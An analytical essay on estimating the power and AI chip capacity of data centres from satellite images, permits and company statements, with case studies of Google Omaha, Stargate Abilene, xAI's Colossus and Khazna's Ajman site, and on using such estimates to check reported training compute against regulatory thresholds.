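Epoch AI usually learns about sites from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other firms' databases. It first heard of Amazon's data centres in Mississippi from the New York Times. Sometimes it finds one site while looking for another. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data centre in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, its researchers noticed Amazon and Microsoft sites there too.

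Epoch AI's list covers perhaps 46 per cent of the world's AI compute capacity and is skewed towards large American sites that opened in 2024 or later. Epoch AI acknowledges that it will miss some obscure sites, and that the many data centres below 100 megawatts could together have a lot of computing capacity.

A news report may give only a data centre's county. In the Mississippi case, the researchers looked through Google Earth images of Madison County and found a large patch of freshly cleared land with buildings that looked like an Amazon data centre they had already identified in Indiana. They also follow construction with free Sentinel-2 satellite images, which are too coarse to show equipment but frequent enough to show when land was cleared and a roof was finished.

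From above, a data centre can look like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI tells them apart by looking for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation together. The cooling equipment appears as rectangular units with fans on top that sometimes look like dark holes, and the generators often have exhaust stacks. Even sites that generate their own power have a substation, because nearly all of them eventually connect to the grid. American substations are usually in the open air, on what looks like a grey slab. In China they are often inside a plain rectangular building, with only the cables showing.

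Counting the fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimetres or less. Epoch AI sometimes adds drone video and thermal images, which help show whether a site is running and what sort of cooling it has.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* rightly points out that Epoch AI's public method does not explain in detail how to analyse the images. Anyone can repeat the arithmetic, but a person must first decide what kind of machine is in the picture, and Epoch AI's worst published mistake happened at that step.

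### From fans to megawatts

Two kinds of cooling equipment matter most here. An air-cooled chiller gives up its heat to outside air, which fans blow across metal coils. A cooling tower lets some of its water evaporate, which carries away much more heat per fan. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model that predicts a unit's capacity from its type, its floor space, and the number and diameter of its fans. Then

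IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from lights and power supplies, so total cooling capacity should fall between IT power and facility power.

Peak PUE is the PUE when the site is at full capacity. It is a little higher than the usual yearly average, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better information. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 for 2025.

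Epoch AI illustrates the method with a close-up of one building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska. The caption counts seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and gives the model's estimate of their total capacity as 210.5 megawatts. It compares this with a permit document that lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. By an industry convention, 3 gallons per minute corresponds to one "cooling tower ton", or 4,396 watts, so

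144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 megawatts

Although the two figures differ by less than 1 per cent, the permit's figure covers twice as many towers. NDEE's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025), from Nebraska's environmental regulator, lists 14 towers on two buildings. The towers have 28 fan cells, each with a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute, for a total of 144,480 gallons per minute. By the permit's figures, one building has about 106 megawatts of cooling.

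Either the model overestimated the cooling by a factor of two, or its figure of 210.5 megawatts covers both buildings and the caption wrongly gives it for one. The second explanation is much more likely, because Epoch AI lists each Omaha building at 79 megawatts of IT power, which is reasonable for 105 megawatts of cooling but far too low for 210.

The backup generators are also evidence that each building's IT power is closer to 79 megawatts than to twice that. NDEE lists 81 main generators for the two buildings. At full load, they burn fuel at a combined rate of about 590 megawatts. If they turn 40 per cent of that into electricity, they can supply roughly 240 megawatts. Two buildings with 79 megawatts of IT power each and a peak PUE of 1.2 need 190 megawatts, which leaves some generators spare. With twice as much IT power, the buildings would need 380 megawatts, more than the generators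 could supply.

So the model does seem to have matched the permit for 14 towers. But dividing 105 megawatts of cooling by 79 megawatts of IT power gives a ratio of 1.33, which is higher than the peak PUE that Epoch AI normally assumes for Google. The ratio should be lower than the PUE, because cooling capacity should be less than facility power. Spare equipment may explain the discrepancy. If one tower in seven is a spare, the ratio falls to 1.14.

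Epoch AI currently estimates the whole site's power at 237 megawatts, or 79 megawatts for each of three buildings. The third building isn't in the permit. Epoch AI assigns it the same power estimate as the others, although its towers are oddly spaced. It also assumes that the building opened at the end of June 2026, because an image from mid-May showed little work left.

### From megawatts to chips

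The next formula divides IT power by the power that each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment:

number of chips = IT power ÷ (rated power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

H100-equivalents = number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Epoch AI sets the server overhead (server power ÷ chip power) at 1.53 and the IT overhead (IT power ÷ server power) at 1.14, based on Nvidia's specifications for its GB200 systems. Their product is 1.74, slightly less than the 1.82 in the earlier H100 example. Epoch AI applies the same 1.74 to other companies' chips, so its chip counts for Google depend on Nvidia's overheads.

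Two industry conventions can each make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia's data sheets usually list a chip's speed "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the arithmetic. Most training runs don't use it, so Epoch AI halves the figure. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two B200 chips, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 chips.

Google has not disclosed which chips are in Omaha, so Epoch AI infers them from who owns the building and when it opened. It estimates which chips each company was acquiring over time and assumes they go into service one quarter after sale. For a Google building that opened in early 2026, it assumes a mix of the TPU v6e and TPU v7, two generations of Google's own AI chip.

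For example, Epoch AI's figure for the third building, which has 79 megawatts, is equal to 111,000 H100s. Epoch AI has presumably assumed that nearly all the chips there are TPU v7s. Its *AI data centers updates* lists 125,600 TPU v7s on 210 megawatts at Lake Mariner, another site with these chips, equal to 293,000 H100s. That is 1.67 kilowatts and 2.33 H100-equivalents per chip. At the same rates, 79 megawatts would run about 47,000 chips, equal to 110,000 H100s.

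| Omaha building | Opening date used by Epoch AI | IT power (megawatts) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 | 40,000 |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 | 48,000 |
| 3 | June 2026 | 79 | 111,000 |
| 4 | January 2028 (projected) | 79 | 304,000 |
| 5 | July 2028 (projected) | 79 | 401,000 |

The power is the same in every row, so the tenfold rise in computing comes entirely from assumptions about chips. If Google had filled the third building with the same chips as the second, the site would have 136,000 H100-equivalents today instead of 199,000, and the cooling towers could look the same. Epoch AI's *Google Papillion* describes another Google site in Nebraska with the same 237 megawatts but only 101,000 H100-equivalents, because its buildings opened earlier and Epoch AI assumes they hold older chips.

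The method also assumes that installed chips stay in place. By Epoch AI's figures, replacing the chips in the first Omaha building with TPU v7s would add about 70,000 H100-equivalents, possibly without any change visible by satellite.

These estimates depend on knowing who owns the chips. In an October 2026 revision, Epoch AI guessed that Meta owned the chips at a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. It also cut the site's projected computing capacity from 3.67 million H100-equivalents to 2.25 million and replaced many of the expected chips with an older type, but listed no change in power. An analyst who finds an undeclared data centre and can't tell whose it is has to choose from a much wider range of chips.

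### How large the errors are

Epoch AI gives several measures of the cooling model's accuracy. The most pessimistic comes from manufacturers' specifications, which suggest that a unit's true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, because capacity depends on operating conditions. For example, the same tower removes more heat when the water entering it is hotter or the outside air is drier.

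Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. In two cases where it obtained the true cooling capacity, its predictions were nearly perfect. In other cases it had only a reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from the number of chips, and its predictions were between 77 and 118 per cent of that value. A prediction of 100 megawatts would then correspond to a reference value between about 85 and 130 megawatts.

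That range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data after initially finding larger errors. The range is therefore partly a measure of fit, like the scores that WorldPop reported for its random forests, and the model may do worse at a new site. Some of the reference values are also estimates themselves. A better test would withhold some sites from the tuning and then predict them, as Guidi and colleagues did with floor area.

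A further analysis by Epoch AI suggests that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an Omaha building, that range is 56 to 111 megawatts. This is the most useful of the figures because it covers the estimates that people use and implies that one in five will be further out.

An error in the power estimate causes a proportional error in the estimated number of chips, and a wrong assumption about the type of chip multiplies that error. The table applies both errors to one 79-megawatt building.

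| Chips assumed to be those in | H100-equivalents at 56 megawatts | At 79 megawatts | At 111 megawatts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papillion, building 1 | 15,000 | 21,000 | 29,000 |
| Omaha, building 1 | 29,000 | 40,000 | 56,000 |
| Omaha, building 2 | 34,000 | 48,000 | 67,000 |
| Omaha, building 3 | 79,000 | 111,000 | 155,000 |

If an analyst were sure that the building opened in 2026, but not whether it held the newest chips or those from two years earlier, the estimate would range from 34,000 to 155,000. The extremes are unlikely, because both errors would have to be large and in the same direction. But choosing between the last two rows changes the estimate by more than the full range produced by a factor of 1.4 in either direction.

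If errors in power and errors in chips are independent, the squares of their logarithms add up. Suppose an analyst wanted 80 per cent of the computing estimates to be within a factor of 1.5. Then, with c as the factor for chips,

(ln 1.5)² = (ln 1.4)² + (ln c)²

This gives c = 1.25, so a factor of 1.25 would have to cover everything that could be wrong about the chips. Epoch AI's own revisions have sometimes been larger. On 6 November 2026, Epoch AI revised its list of chips at Huawei's data centre in Wuhu, China, which lowered its estimate of the site's computing capacity from 97,000 H100-equivalents to 53,000, a factor of 1.8. The estimated power barely changed, from 199 megawatts to 197. Epoch AI made a smaller revision for the first two buildings at Omaha, from 108,000 H100-equivalents to 88,000, with the estimated power unchanged at 158 megawatts.

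As with population densities, adding up many sites doesn't reduce an error they all share, such as assuming that companies install chips one quarter after buying them when it takes two quarters.

### Six estimates for Stargate Abilene

Epoch AI's best defence against such errors is to find several kinds of evidence about the same building. For Stargate Abilene, it has six estimates of facility power per building, based on company reports, the cooling model and the number of chips. They range from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI chose 147 as the most trustworthy.

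The power calculation based on chips is easy to repeat. According to Epoch AI, the first building has about 50,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips, which are rated at 1,200 watts in this type of server. The chips draw 60 megawatts, the servers 92 and all the IT equipment 105. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the building needs 147 megawatts. If "50,000 GB200s" had meant 50,000 two-chip modules, the building would have needed twice as much, well above the highest of the six estimates. An estimate of power can settle what a loosely worded company statement means, even when it is too rough to check the exact number of chips.

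The electrical equipment is also consistent with this. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, the site has a 200-megawatt substation and a one-gigawatt substation, which is 150 megawatts for each of the eight buildings.

In September 2026 Clay Magouyrk of Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, "representing 618 megawatts". That is 103 megawatts per building, the same IT power that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported earlier. Epoch AI then lowered its projection for the finished campus from 843 megawatts to 824. The small correction suggests that the Abilene estimate was close, but it is a weak test of the cooling model, because Epoch AI already had Crusoe's figure when it made the estimate.

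Images are less reliable for judging when a building starts operating. On 24 March 2026, buildings 3 and 4 at Abilene looked complete from above, but the researchers noticed fewer parked cars beside them than beside the first two and suspected that they weren't fully running. A month later Oracle announced that 200 megawatts were in operation at the site, which is two buildings' worth. Counting every finished building in March would have given an estimate twice the site's operating capacity.

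Epoch AI now counts all eight buildings, with 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. It added the last two on 1 November because building 3 had taken about seven months to go from a similar stage of construction to operation. A quarter of the current figure therefore depends on the last two buildings having kept to a similar schedule. Epoch AI also infers the type of chip in the later buildings, partly from their slightly larger chillers, which suggest the newer B300. A mistake about the chip would hardly change the estimate, since Epoch AI's figures give B200s and B300s the same 8-bit speed.

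### Misidentified fans at Fairwater

At Microsoft's Fairwater data centre in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers mistook large fans for evaporative cooling towers and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts. They realised that this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the equipment was air-cooled.

The mistake is easy to reconstruct. According to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft announces world's most powerful AI data center*, Fairwater cools its water with 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 metres) across. At Omaha, each 5.5-metre fan accounts for about 7.5 megawatts of evaporative cooling. If capacity grows with the area of the fan, a 6.1-metre fan would account for 9.2 megawatts, and 172 of them for about 1.6 gigawatts. (This is also further evidence that the Omaha figure covers 14 towers. With seven, the same calculation would have given more than 3 gigawatts.)

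Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now puts the building's IT power at 369 megawatts, about a quarter of the first estimate. It bases this figure partly on company disclosures and regulatory filings, and doesn't list the cooling model among its methods for the site. The error was noticed because the first estimate was implausibly high. If the building had had fewer fans, the same misidentification might have produced a believable estimate of 600 megawatts for a 150-megawatt building, and the building's size would not necessarily have revealed the mistake.

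### Amazon's buildings without visible fans

Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the model can't estimate them. One such building can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. This is a serious gap, because Epoch AI ranks an Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, as the second-largest AI data centre by IT power, at 1,037 megawatts.

Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* relies on regulatory filings, outside reporting and the appearance of the buildings. The researchers count the roofs and generators, and assume that a building starts operating about five months after its roof is finished. In June 2025 they judged seven buildings to be operating, with 398 megawatts of IT power. That October the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. Epoch AI considers that number a good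 fit for seven buildings. This supports the estimate, but a round number from a chief executive can't confirm the power figure very closely.

Epoch AI expects this design to become rarer as racks use more power. Cooling units under construction beside the newest buildings at New Carlisle in June 2026 offer some support for that. For now, an observer can recognise the older design mainly by comparing a building with other Amazon buildings, as the researchers did in Mississippi, which wouldn't help if nobody had seen the owner's buildings before.

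### What permits and disclosures add

Images show what is on the ground now, while permits can show what the owner intends to build, how large the machines are and sometimes who the owner is. In the United States, data centres normally need an air-quality permit because their diesel generators pollute, and the application often includes the address, blueprints and the capacity of each generator. The Omaha permit is in the name of Westwood Solutions LLC, which Gonzalez (2023), in *Google Seeks To Stretch Farther In Northwest Omaha*, used city documents to identify as Google's representative.

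The same permit files show that Google has room to expand. The original construction permit allowed 176 main generators, and the first two buildings used 81. In July 2026, the Nebraska Department of Water, Energy, and Environment's *Westwood Solutions LLC* announced a proposed permit for 76 more generators and 24 more cooling towers. At about 40 generators per building, the total of 252 would serve six buildings, one more than Epoch AI projects. The land set aside for buildings 4 and 5 was still empty in May, so no image could have shown this potential expansion.

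Owners often size their generators to carry the whole data centre at peak load, so generator capacity is a convenient check on power. Epoch AI warns that some sites have far less backup, and that this is increasingly true of the largest ones. Counting generators at those sites would underestimate their power.

Plans also change, and new images are the best way to find out that an old permit or forecast no longer applies. Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of Fairwater in January 2025, and by May 2026 workers were preparing the ground for a new design with nine buildings. The regional grid operator had planned for 1,480 megawatts of Microsoft demand there in 2026, but Epoch AI doesn't expect the second building to open until February 2027, when the two buildings will have a combined 737 megawatts of IT power.

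Company statements are often the only evidence of who uses the chips, because AI developers rent many of them from cloud companies under unpublished contracts. Epoch AI names a user for 71 of the 96 sites in its data tables and marks some of those names as speculative, including Google DeepMind at Omaha. It also records whether each chip type and quantity came from a company or from its own estimate.

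The amount of this paperwork available depends on where the data centre is. Local governments in the United States differ in what they put online, and rules in other countries differ more. An analyst who has no permits or company statements must base the whole estimate on the images, which don't show buildings that the owner hasn't started.

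## Company statements checked against Colossus and Ajman

When an owner publishes figures for a data centre, images and utility records can sometimes show whether they are plausible. The Federation of American Scientists tried this in 2026 on two sites. Colossus, which Elon Musk's AI company xAI had built in Memphis, Tennessee, was already running. The developer Khazna was still building the other site, in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates.

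### Substations and cooling at Colossus

xAI started converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* puts 100,000 H100s there by early September. By February 2025 it lists 200,000 chips, three-quarters of them H100s and the rest the closely related H200. The February figure comes mainly from Musk and xAI. The site's electricity supply offers a way to check it.

In July 2024 the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), marked two substations on a satellite picture of the site, an old one that could supply 8 megawatts and a planned one that would supply 150. The Federation of American Scientists found a third in an image from October 2025. It was about the same size as the 150-megawatt substation, so the federation's analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 megawatts.

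The utility's figures agree with this. In May 2025, MLGW (2025) reported that Colossus was receiving 150 megawatts, 8 from the old substation and 142 from the new one. xAI had asked for another 150, for a total of 300, and was paying for a further substation to deliver it. But this agreement is weak evidence that an analyst can judge a substation's capacity from its size, because the utility had published its figures five months before the image was taken.

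Epoch AI's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 megawatts for Colossus, which the federation describes as in line with the expected 300. The range does include 300, but it is wide enough to include 220 and 480 as well. At about 1.4 kilowatts of IT power per H100 and a PUE of 1.4, it corresponds to 100,000 to 260,000 chips. If xAI had installed only half of the 200,000 chips it claimed, no one could have told from the cooling estimate.

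### The turbine dispute

xAI didn't wait for the second large substation. Soon after announcing the project in June 2024, it began installing gas turbines beside the building. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *Inside Memphis’ fight against xAI* gives a timeline of the dispute that followed, though the center is a party to it and represents local groups that opposed the turbines. In August 2024 it asked the Shelby County Health Department for any permits for the site, and the department found none. In January 2025 xAI applied for a permit for 15 turbines.

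Aerial photographs the center obtained in April 2025 showed 35 turbines. Its press release, *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), gives their combined capacity as 422 megawatts, almost the same as a public gas power station in nearby Brownsville.

The mayor of Memphis, Paul Young, then said that only 15 of the 35 were running. A turbine looks much the same in ordinary aerial photographs whether or not it is running, so the center arranged another flight later that month with a thermal camera. According to DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025), 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat, far more than the mayor had said were running.

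A hot turbine may not be running at full power, though. Thirty-three turbines of average size could generate about 400 megawatts. In PBS's *Memphis Light, Gas and Water*, an interview from before the second large substation came into service, the utility's representative said that the first 150 megawatts powered about half of what was in the building and that temporary turbines powered the rest. The turbines would then have been supplying only about 150 megawatts. If the same was true in April, multiplying the number of hot turbines by their capacity would have overestimated their output by a factor of more than two and a half.

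xAI's defence was that the turbines were temporary. A blog post by the programmer Willison (2025) quotes an account of a webinar in which a speaker argued on this basis that the 35 turbines needed no permits, because temporary sources can stay in place for up to 364 days. The county seems to have agreed. In July 2025 the health department approved 15 permanent turbines and, by the Southern Environmental Law Center's account, adopted a policy that any company could run temporary ones without a permit.

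In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency stated in a revised standard that even temporary turbines need permits, which supports the center's reading of the law. By then xAI had removed the extra turbines, and a local board had dismissed the center's appeal as moot.

The Federation of American Scientists says the 35 turbines clearly breached permits for 15 that xAI had the chance to obtain in 2024. The date is probably a mistake, since the county had no permits on file that August and DeSmog dates the application to January 2025. The images could show only how many turbines there were and how many were hot, not whether xAI legally needed permits for them. By October 2025, the federation could see 12 turbines at the site, within the limit of 15.

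xAI also used turbines for its next data centre, Colossus 2, which in mid-2026 was the largest in the world by AI compute capacity, at 1,475,000 H100-equivalents according to Epoch AI. It put them across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* counts 27, with a capacity of nearly 500 megawatts, and Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* describes thermal drone footage of them. An analyst who examined only the data centre in Memphis would have missed this entire power supply.

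Someone had to fly an aircraft or drone near each of these sites, which wouldn't be possible in a country that forbids it. A thermal satellite might work instead. The Federation of American Scientists points to HotSat-2, a commercial one launched in March 2026 with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation expects that such images could show heat from roofs, chillers and substations, but has not tested this. For now, the evidence that thermal images can reveal activity comes mostly from turbines, which are much hotter than a data centre's roof.

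### A limit on the number of chips

The visible power supply limits how many chips xAI could plausibly claim to run at Colossus. In April 2025, the site could draw 150 megawatts from the grid and generate up to 422, a total of 572. Epoch AI estimates that its 200,000 chips needed 278 megawatts of IT power. With a PUE between 1.2 and 1.4, the whole facility would need 334 to 389 megawatts, so there was enough power for all the chips.

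Twice as many chips, or 400,000 H100s, would have needed at least 667 megawatts, more than the site could get, so an analyst could have disproved a claim that large. This check could not have ruled out a claim of 290,000, and it works only if the analyst has found every source of power.

In July 2025 xAI added 30,000 of the newer B200 chips, which raised the site's capacity to 276,000 H100-equivalents and its IT power to 340 megawatts. In September an image showed that some chillers were gone and that the third substation did not seem to be connected yet. Epoch AI cut its estimate to 209,000 H100-equivalents, then returned it to 276,000 starting in November, when it expected the substation to be working. An image from February 2026 showed cables running from the substation to the building. The chips had probably been inside all along, and Epoch AI lowered its estimate because it doubted that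 the site could power and cool all of them at once.

In May 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, announced that it would rent all of Colossus, by then called Colossus 1. It said the site had more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 chips, close to Epoch AI's figures of 340 megawatts and 230,000 chips. The similarity is encouraging but is not independent confirmation, because Epoch AI had taken its chip counts from Musk's statements.

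At full load, the facility would need between 408 and 476 megawatts to supply 340 megawatts of IT power, well above the 300 megawatts that the utility, MLGW, says xAI had requested from the grid. The site must either get some power from turbines or run below full capacity. MLGW also says xAI has agreed to use less grid electricity when demand is high.

### Ajman's announced and visible progress

At Ajman the claims were about dates. In October 2024 Khazna announced a 100-megawatt data centre there, with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. *Khazna announces the UAE’s first AI-optimised data center* (2024), from the local electricity supplier EtihadWE, reports that Khazna had broken ground, would finish within 15 months and would have the site operating by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from October 2024 is January 2026, after the planned opening, but Khazna may have planned to open some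 halls early.

| Date | Khazna's statement | Satellite image |
|---|---|---|
| 3 May 2024 | | Two fenced construction yards |
| Mid-October 2024 | Ground broken; operating by the third quarter of 2025 | Site outline and disturbed ground |
| 3 April 2025 | | Foundations unfinished, especially in the east |
| 21 April 2025 | Steel structures complete; first phase due in December 2026 | |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | | Pale slabs, probably concrete, on a dark base layer |
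| 22 August 2025 | | Metal frame nearly complete; foundation still bare at the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | | Roof well advanced |

A free Sentinel-2 image from 14 October 2024 confirmed the claim to have broken ground, even though each pixel covers 10 metres.

The claim about the steel, which MEED's *Khazna breaks ground on new UAE data centre projects* also reports, was probably false. The Federation of American Scientists rejects it because an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations. The builders might have worked very fast in the 18 days that followed, but the images from May, June and August rule this out. The federation allows that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". It could have meant, for example, that a factory had finished making them.

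The images also made the original opening date implausible. According to the federation, data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, but Khazna had planned to open the site less than a year after announcing it. MEED's *Khazna completes works on 300MW UAE AI data centres* (2026) reports that the company was preparing to hand over the site in early December 2026, about 26 months after the announcement, which is closer to the usual construction time than to the company's schedule.

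None of this tests the claimed 100 megawatts. At the median power density that Guidi and colleagues found for hyperscale sites, Ajman's 100,000 square metres would support 156 megawatts, so the building's size is consistent with 100 megawatts but also with much more. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that images of open foundations might show where the rows of racks will stand, which would help analysts estimate capacity before the roof goes on, but it doesn't attempt this for Ajman.

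Progress at one site can also help predict progress at another. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* compares Ajman with two 100-megawatt buildings in Abu Dhabi. In November 2025 these looked three to six months behind Ajman, but work on them was moving faster, so Epoch AI projected they would be operating by December 2026. According to MEED, Khazna had finished the works and begun commissioning in Abu Dhabi by 9 December. The forecast was close but slightly early, and it relied on Khazna's revised date for Ajman as well as on the images.

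### What developers have to report

Governments that regulate AI models mostly ask about training compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting that threshold. The developer must also document the model's training compute, training time and energy use, and give this information to the Commission's AI Office on request.

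California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, and the largest must also publish a safety framework. The act does not require them to disclose exact training compute.

Neither law requires developers to list their data centres or chips, so a regulator who wants to check a reported figure against physical evidence has to link a training run to a site.

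### The most that a site could have trained

If the regulator knows which chips a developer used, and for how long, the training compute cannot exceed

number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × duration

Utilisation is the fraction of peak speed that the chips reach on average. Take 200,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic. Suppose they reach 40 per cent of it for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. Then

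200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 = 6.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

This is an upper bound only if 40 per cent is the highest utilisation the developer could have achieved. Otherwise it is an estimate of what a busy site would have done. The table shows how the result depends on the assumptions.

| Change to the example | Result (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| None | 6.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 100,000 chips instead of 200,000 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ |
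| 150 days instead of 100 | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 60% utilisation | 1.0 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the peak speed | 1.4 × 10²⁷ |
| 16-bit arithmetic at 100% utilisation | 1.7 × 10²⁷ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at 100% utilisation | 3.5 × 10²⁷ |

xAI's Grok models provide a comparison. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest known run at the time. Both are below 6.9 × 10²⁶.

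By Epoch AI's timeline, Colossus had only 100,000 chips for most of the months before xAI released Grok 3 in February 2025, so 200,000 is the wrong number for checking that model. At 40 per cent utilisation, 100,000 chips would have needed 133 days to perform the estimated 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. That fits within the 168 days from 2 September 2024 to 17 February 2025, with about five weeks to spare, or more if xAI switched on some of the additional chips early. Dated evidence of the build-out allows a much stricter check than the final number of chips alone.

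Grok 4 shows how much utilisation matters. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 246 million H100-hours, or 51 days on 200,000 chips. At 40 per cent utilisation, those chip-hours produce 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. To reach 5 × 10²⁶, the chips would have had to average 56 per cent, or do some of the work in 8-bit arithmetic. Epoch AI warns that its estimates for Grok 4 rely largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague. Comparing these estimates with a bound calculated from xAI's chip count therefore mostly tests whether the company's statements are consistent with each other.

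Energy gives a second check, and one that draws on the utility's records. Epoch AI calculates that Grok 4's training used 310 gigawatt-hours:

246 million hours × 0.7 kW × 2.03 × 1.2 × 0.75 ≈ 310 GWh

Here 0.7 kilowatts is the H100's rated power, 2.03 allows for the other IT equipment, 1.2 is the PUE, and 0.75 adjusts for chips usually drawing less than their rated power. The resulting energy use averages about 250 megawatts over 51 days. Before the second large substation opened, the grid supplied only 150 megawatts, so turbines would have had to supply the other 100 megawatts. Colossus had enough turbines to do this, so the estimate is physically possible. A regulator could make the same comparison with the energy figure in a developer's EU documentation.

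### When the bound applies

All of this assumes that the run took place only at the site in question. That was reasonable for xAI in early 2025, but it soon stopped being so. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, was using 615,000 H100-equivalents in December 2025, with less than half of them at Colossus 1. A bound based on that site alone would be far too low for a run that also used Colossus 2.

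The owner of the chips may not be the developer using them. Anthropic has been using Colossus 1 since about June 2026, so the site's capacity no longer limits what SpaceXAI can train. It doesn't limit Anthropic either, because Anthropic was already using roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents elsewhere. The images don't show the change of user, which became public only because the companies announced it.

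A regulator also has to know the type of chip. The 30,000 B200s at Colossus make up 13 per cent of the chips but 28 per cent of the computing capacity. The regulator also needs to ask which number format the developer used, since a run in 8-bit arithmetic can perform twice as many operations on the same H100s in the same time. The length of a training run is harder still to establish from outside, because a building that runs continuously looks the same before, during and after the run.

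### Reports above and below the bound

Suppose a developer reports a run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP on 200,000 H100s in 100 days. That is impossible, even in 8-bit arithmetic with every chip at full speed. Either the figure is wrong or the regulator has the wrong facts about the run, which may have lasted longer, used faster chips or involved another site. Any of these would be worth investigating. A report of 9 × 10²⁶ would also exceed 6.9 × 10²⁶, but it would be much less suspicious because a utilisation of 52 per cent would explain it.

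But a developer who wants to avoid regulation has a reason to report too little. Suppose the true figure is 6 × 10²⁶ and the developer reports 9 × 10²⁵, just under California's threshold. That report would be far below the bound, but so are most honest reports, because developers use their chips for many other things. Epoch AI found that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 to serve users and about half for research and development. In 2024, most of its research and development computing went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs used less than a quarter of OpenAI's capacity that year.

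A large site can also do many separate training runs. In *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, Lee (2025) calculated that figure for one month at the largest data centre of December 2025. The same chips could instead have been used for one much larger run that month, and nothing outside the building would have looked different.

To catch a report that is too low, a regulator needs evidence about the model itself. One method is to estimate training compute from a model's scores on standard tests, since models with more training compute tend to score higher. When Epoch AI tried this on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90 per cent range from 1.1 to 5.0. A developer who reported 9 × 10²⁵ instead of 6 × 10²⁶ would be understating by a factor of 6.7, which might be just large enough to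 detect. But Epoch AI does not use the method for reasoning models, which now include most leading models, because they also improve their scores by doing extra computation when they answer.

A regulator can use the bound to show that a developer stayed below a compute threshold only when the developer's available capacity is small. At 40 per cent utilisation, it takes about 29,000 H100s to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. A developer with only 10,000 would fall short in that time even if they ran at full 16-bit speed throughout. The regulator would also have to be sure that the developer had no other chips. The EU's threshold is harder to police in this way, because about 2,900 H100s could reach it in 100 days. Those chips would need only about 4 megawatts of IT power and could fit into a building far smaller than any of the sites described here.

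## China: buildings, power and chips that do not match

The checks on Colossus depended on a utility that published what it supplied and on opponents who could hire an aircraft. Analysts studying Chinese data centres seldom have comparable sources. Many owners also have a strong reason to stay silent, because the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China since October 2022. Satellite images still show the buildings, while tenders, company filings and customs records give some idea of the chips, but the two kinds of evidence often disagree.

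### The plans for Xinjiang and Qinghai

In July 2025 Bloomberg used investment approvals, tenders and company filings to report on data centres planned for China's western deserts. Local governments in Xinjiang and neighbouring Qinghai had approved 39 projects in the last quarter of 2024, and by June 2025 at least seven had started construction or issued tenders, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. The developers planned to install more than 115,000 of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips, which US rules barred from China at the time. About 80,500 of them would go to a single state-owned compound in Yiwu County, Xinjiang, according to Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs*. At 1.4 kilowatts each, those 80,500 chips would need about 113 megawatts of IT power, a third of Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1.

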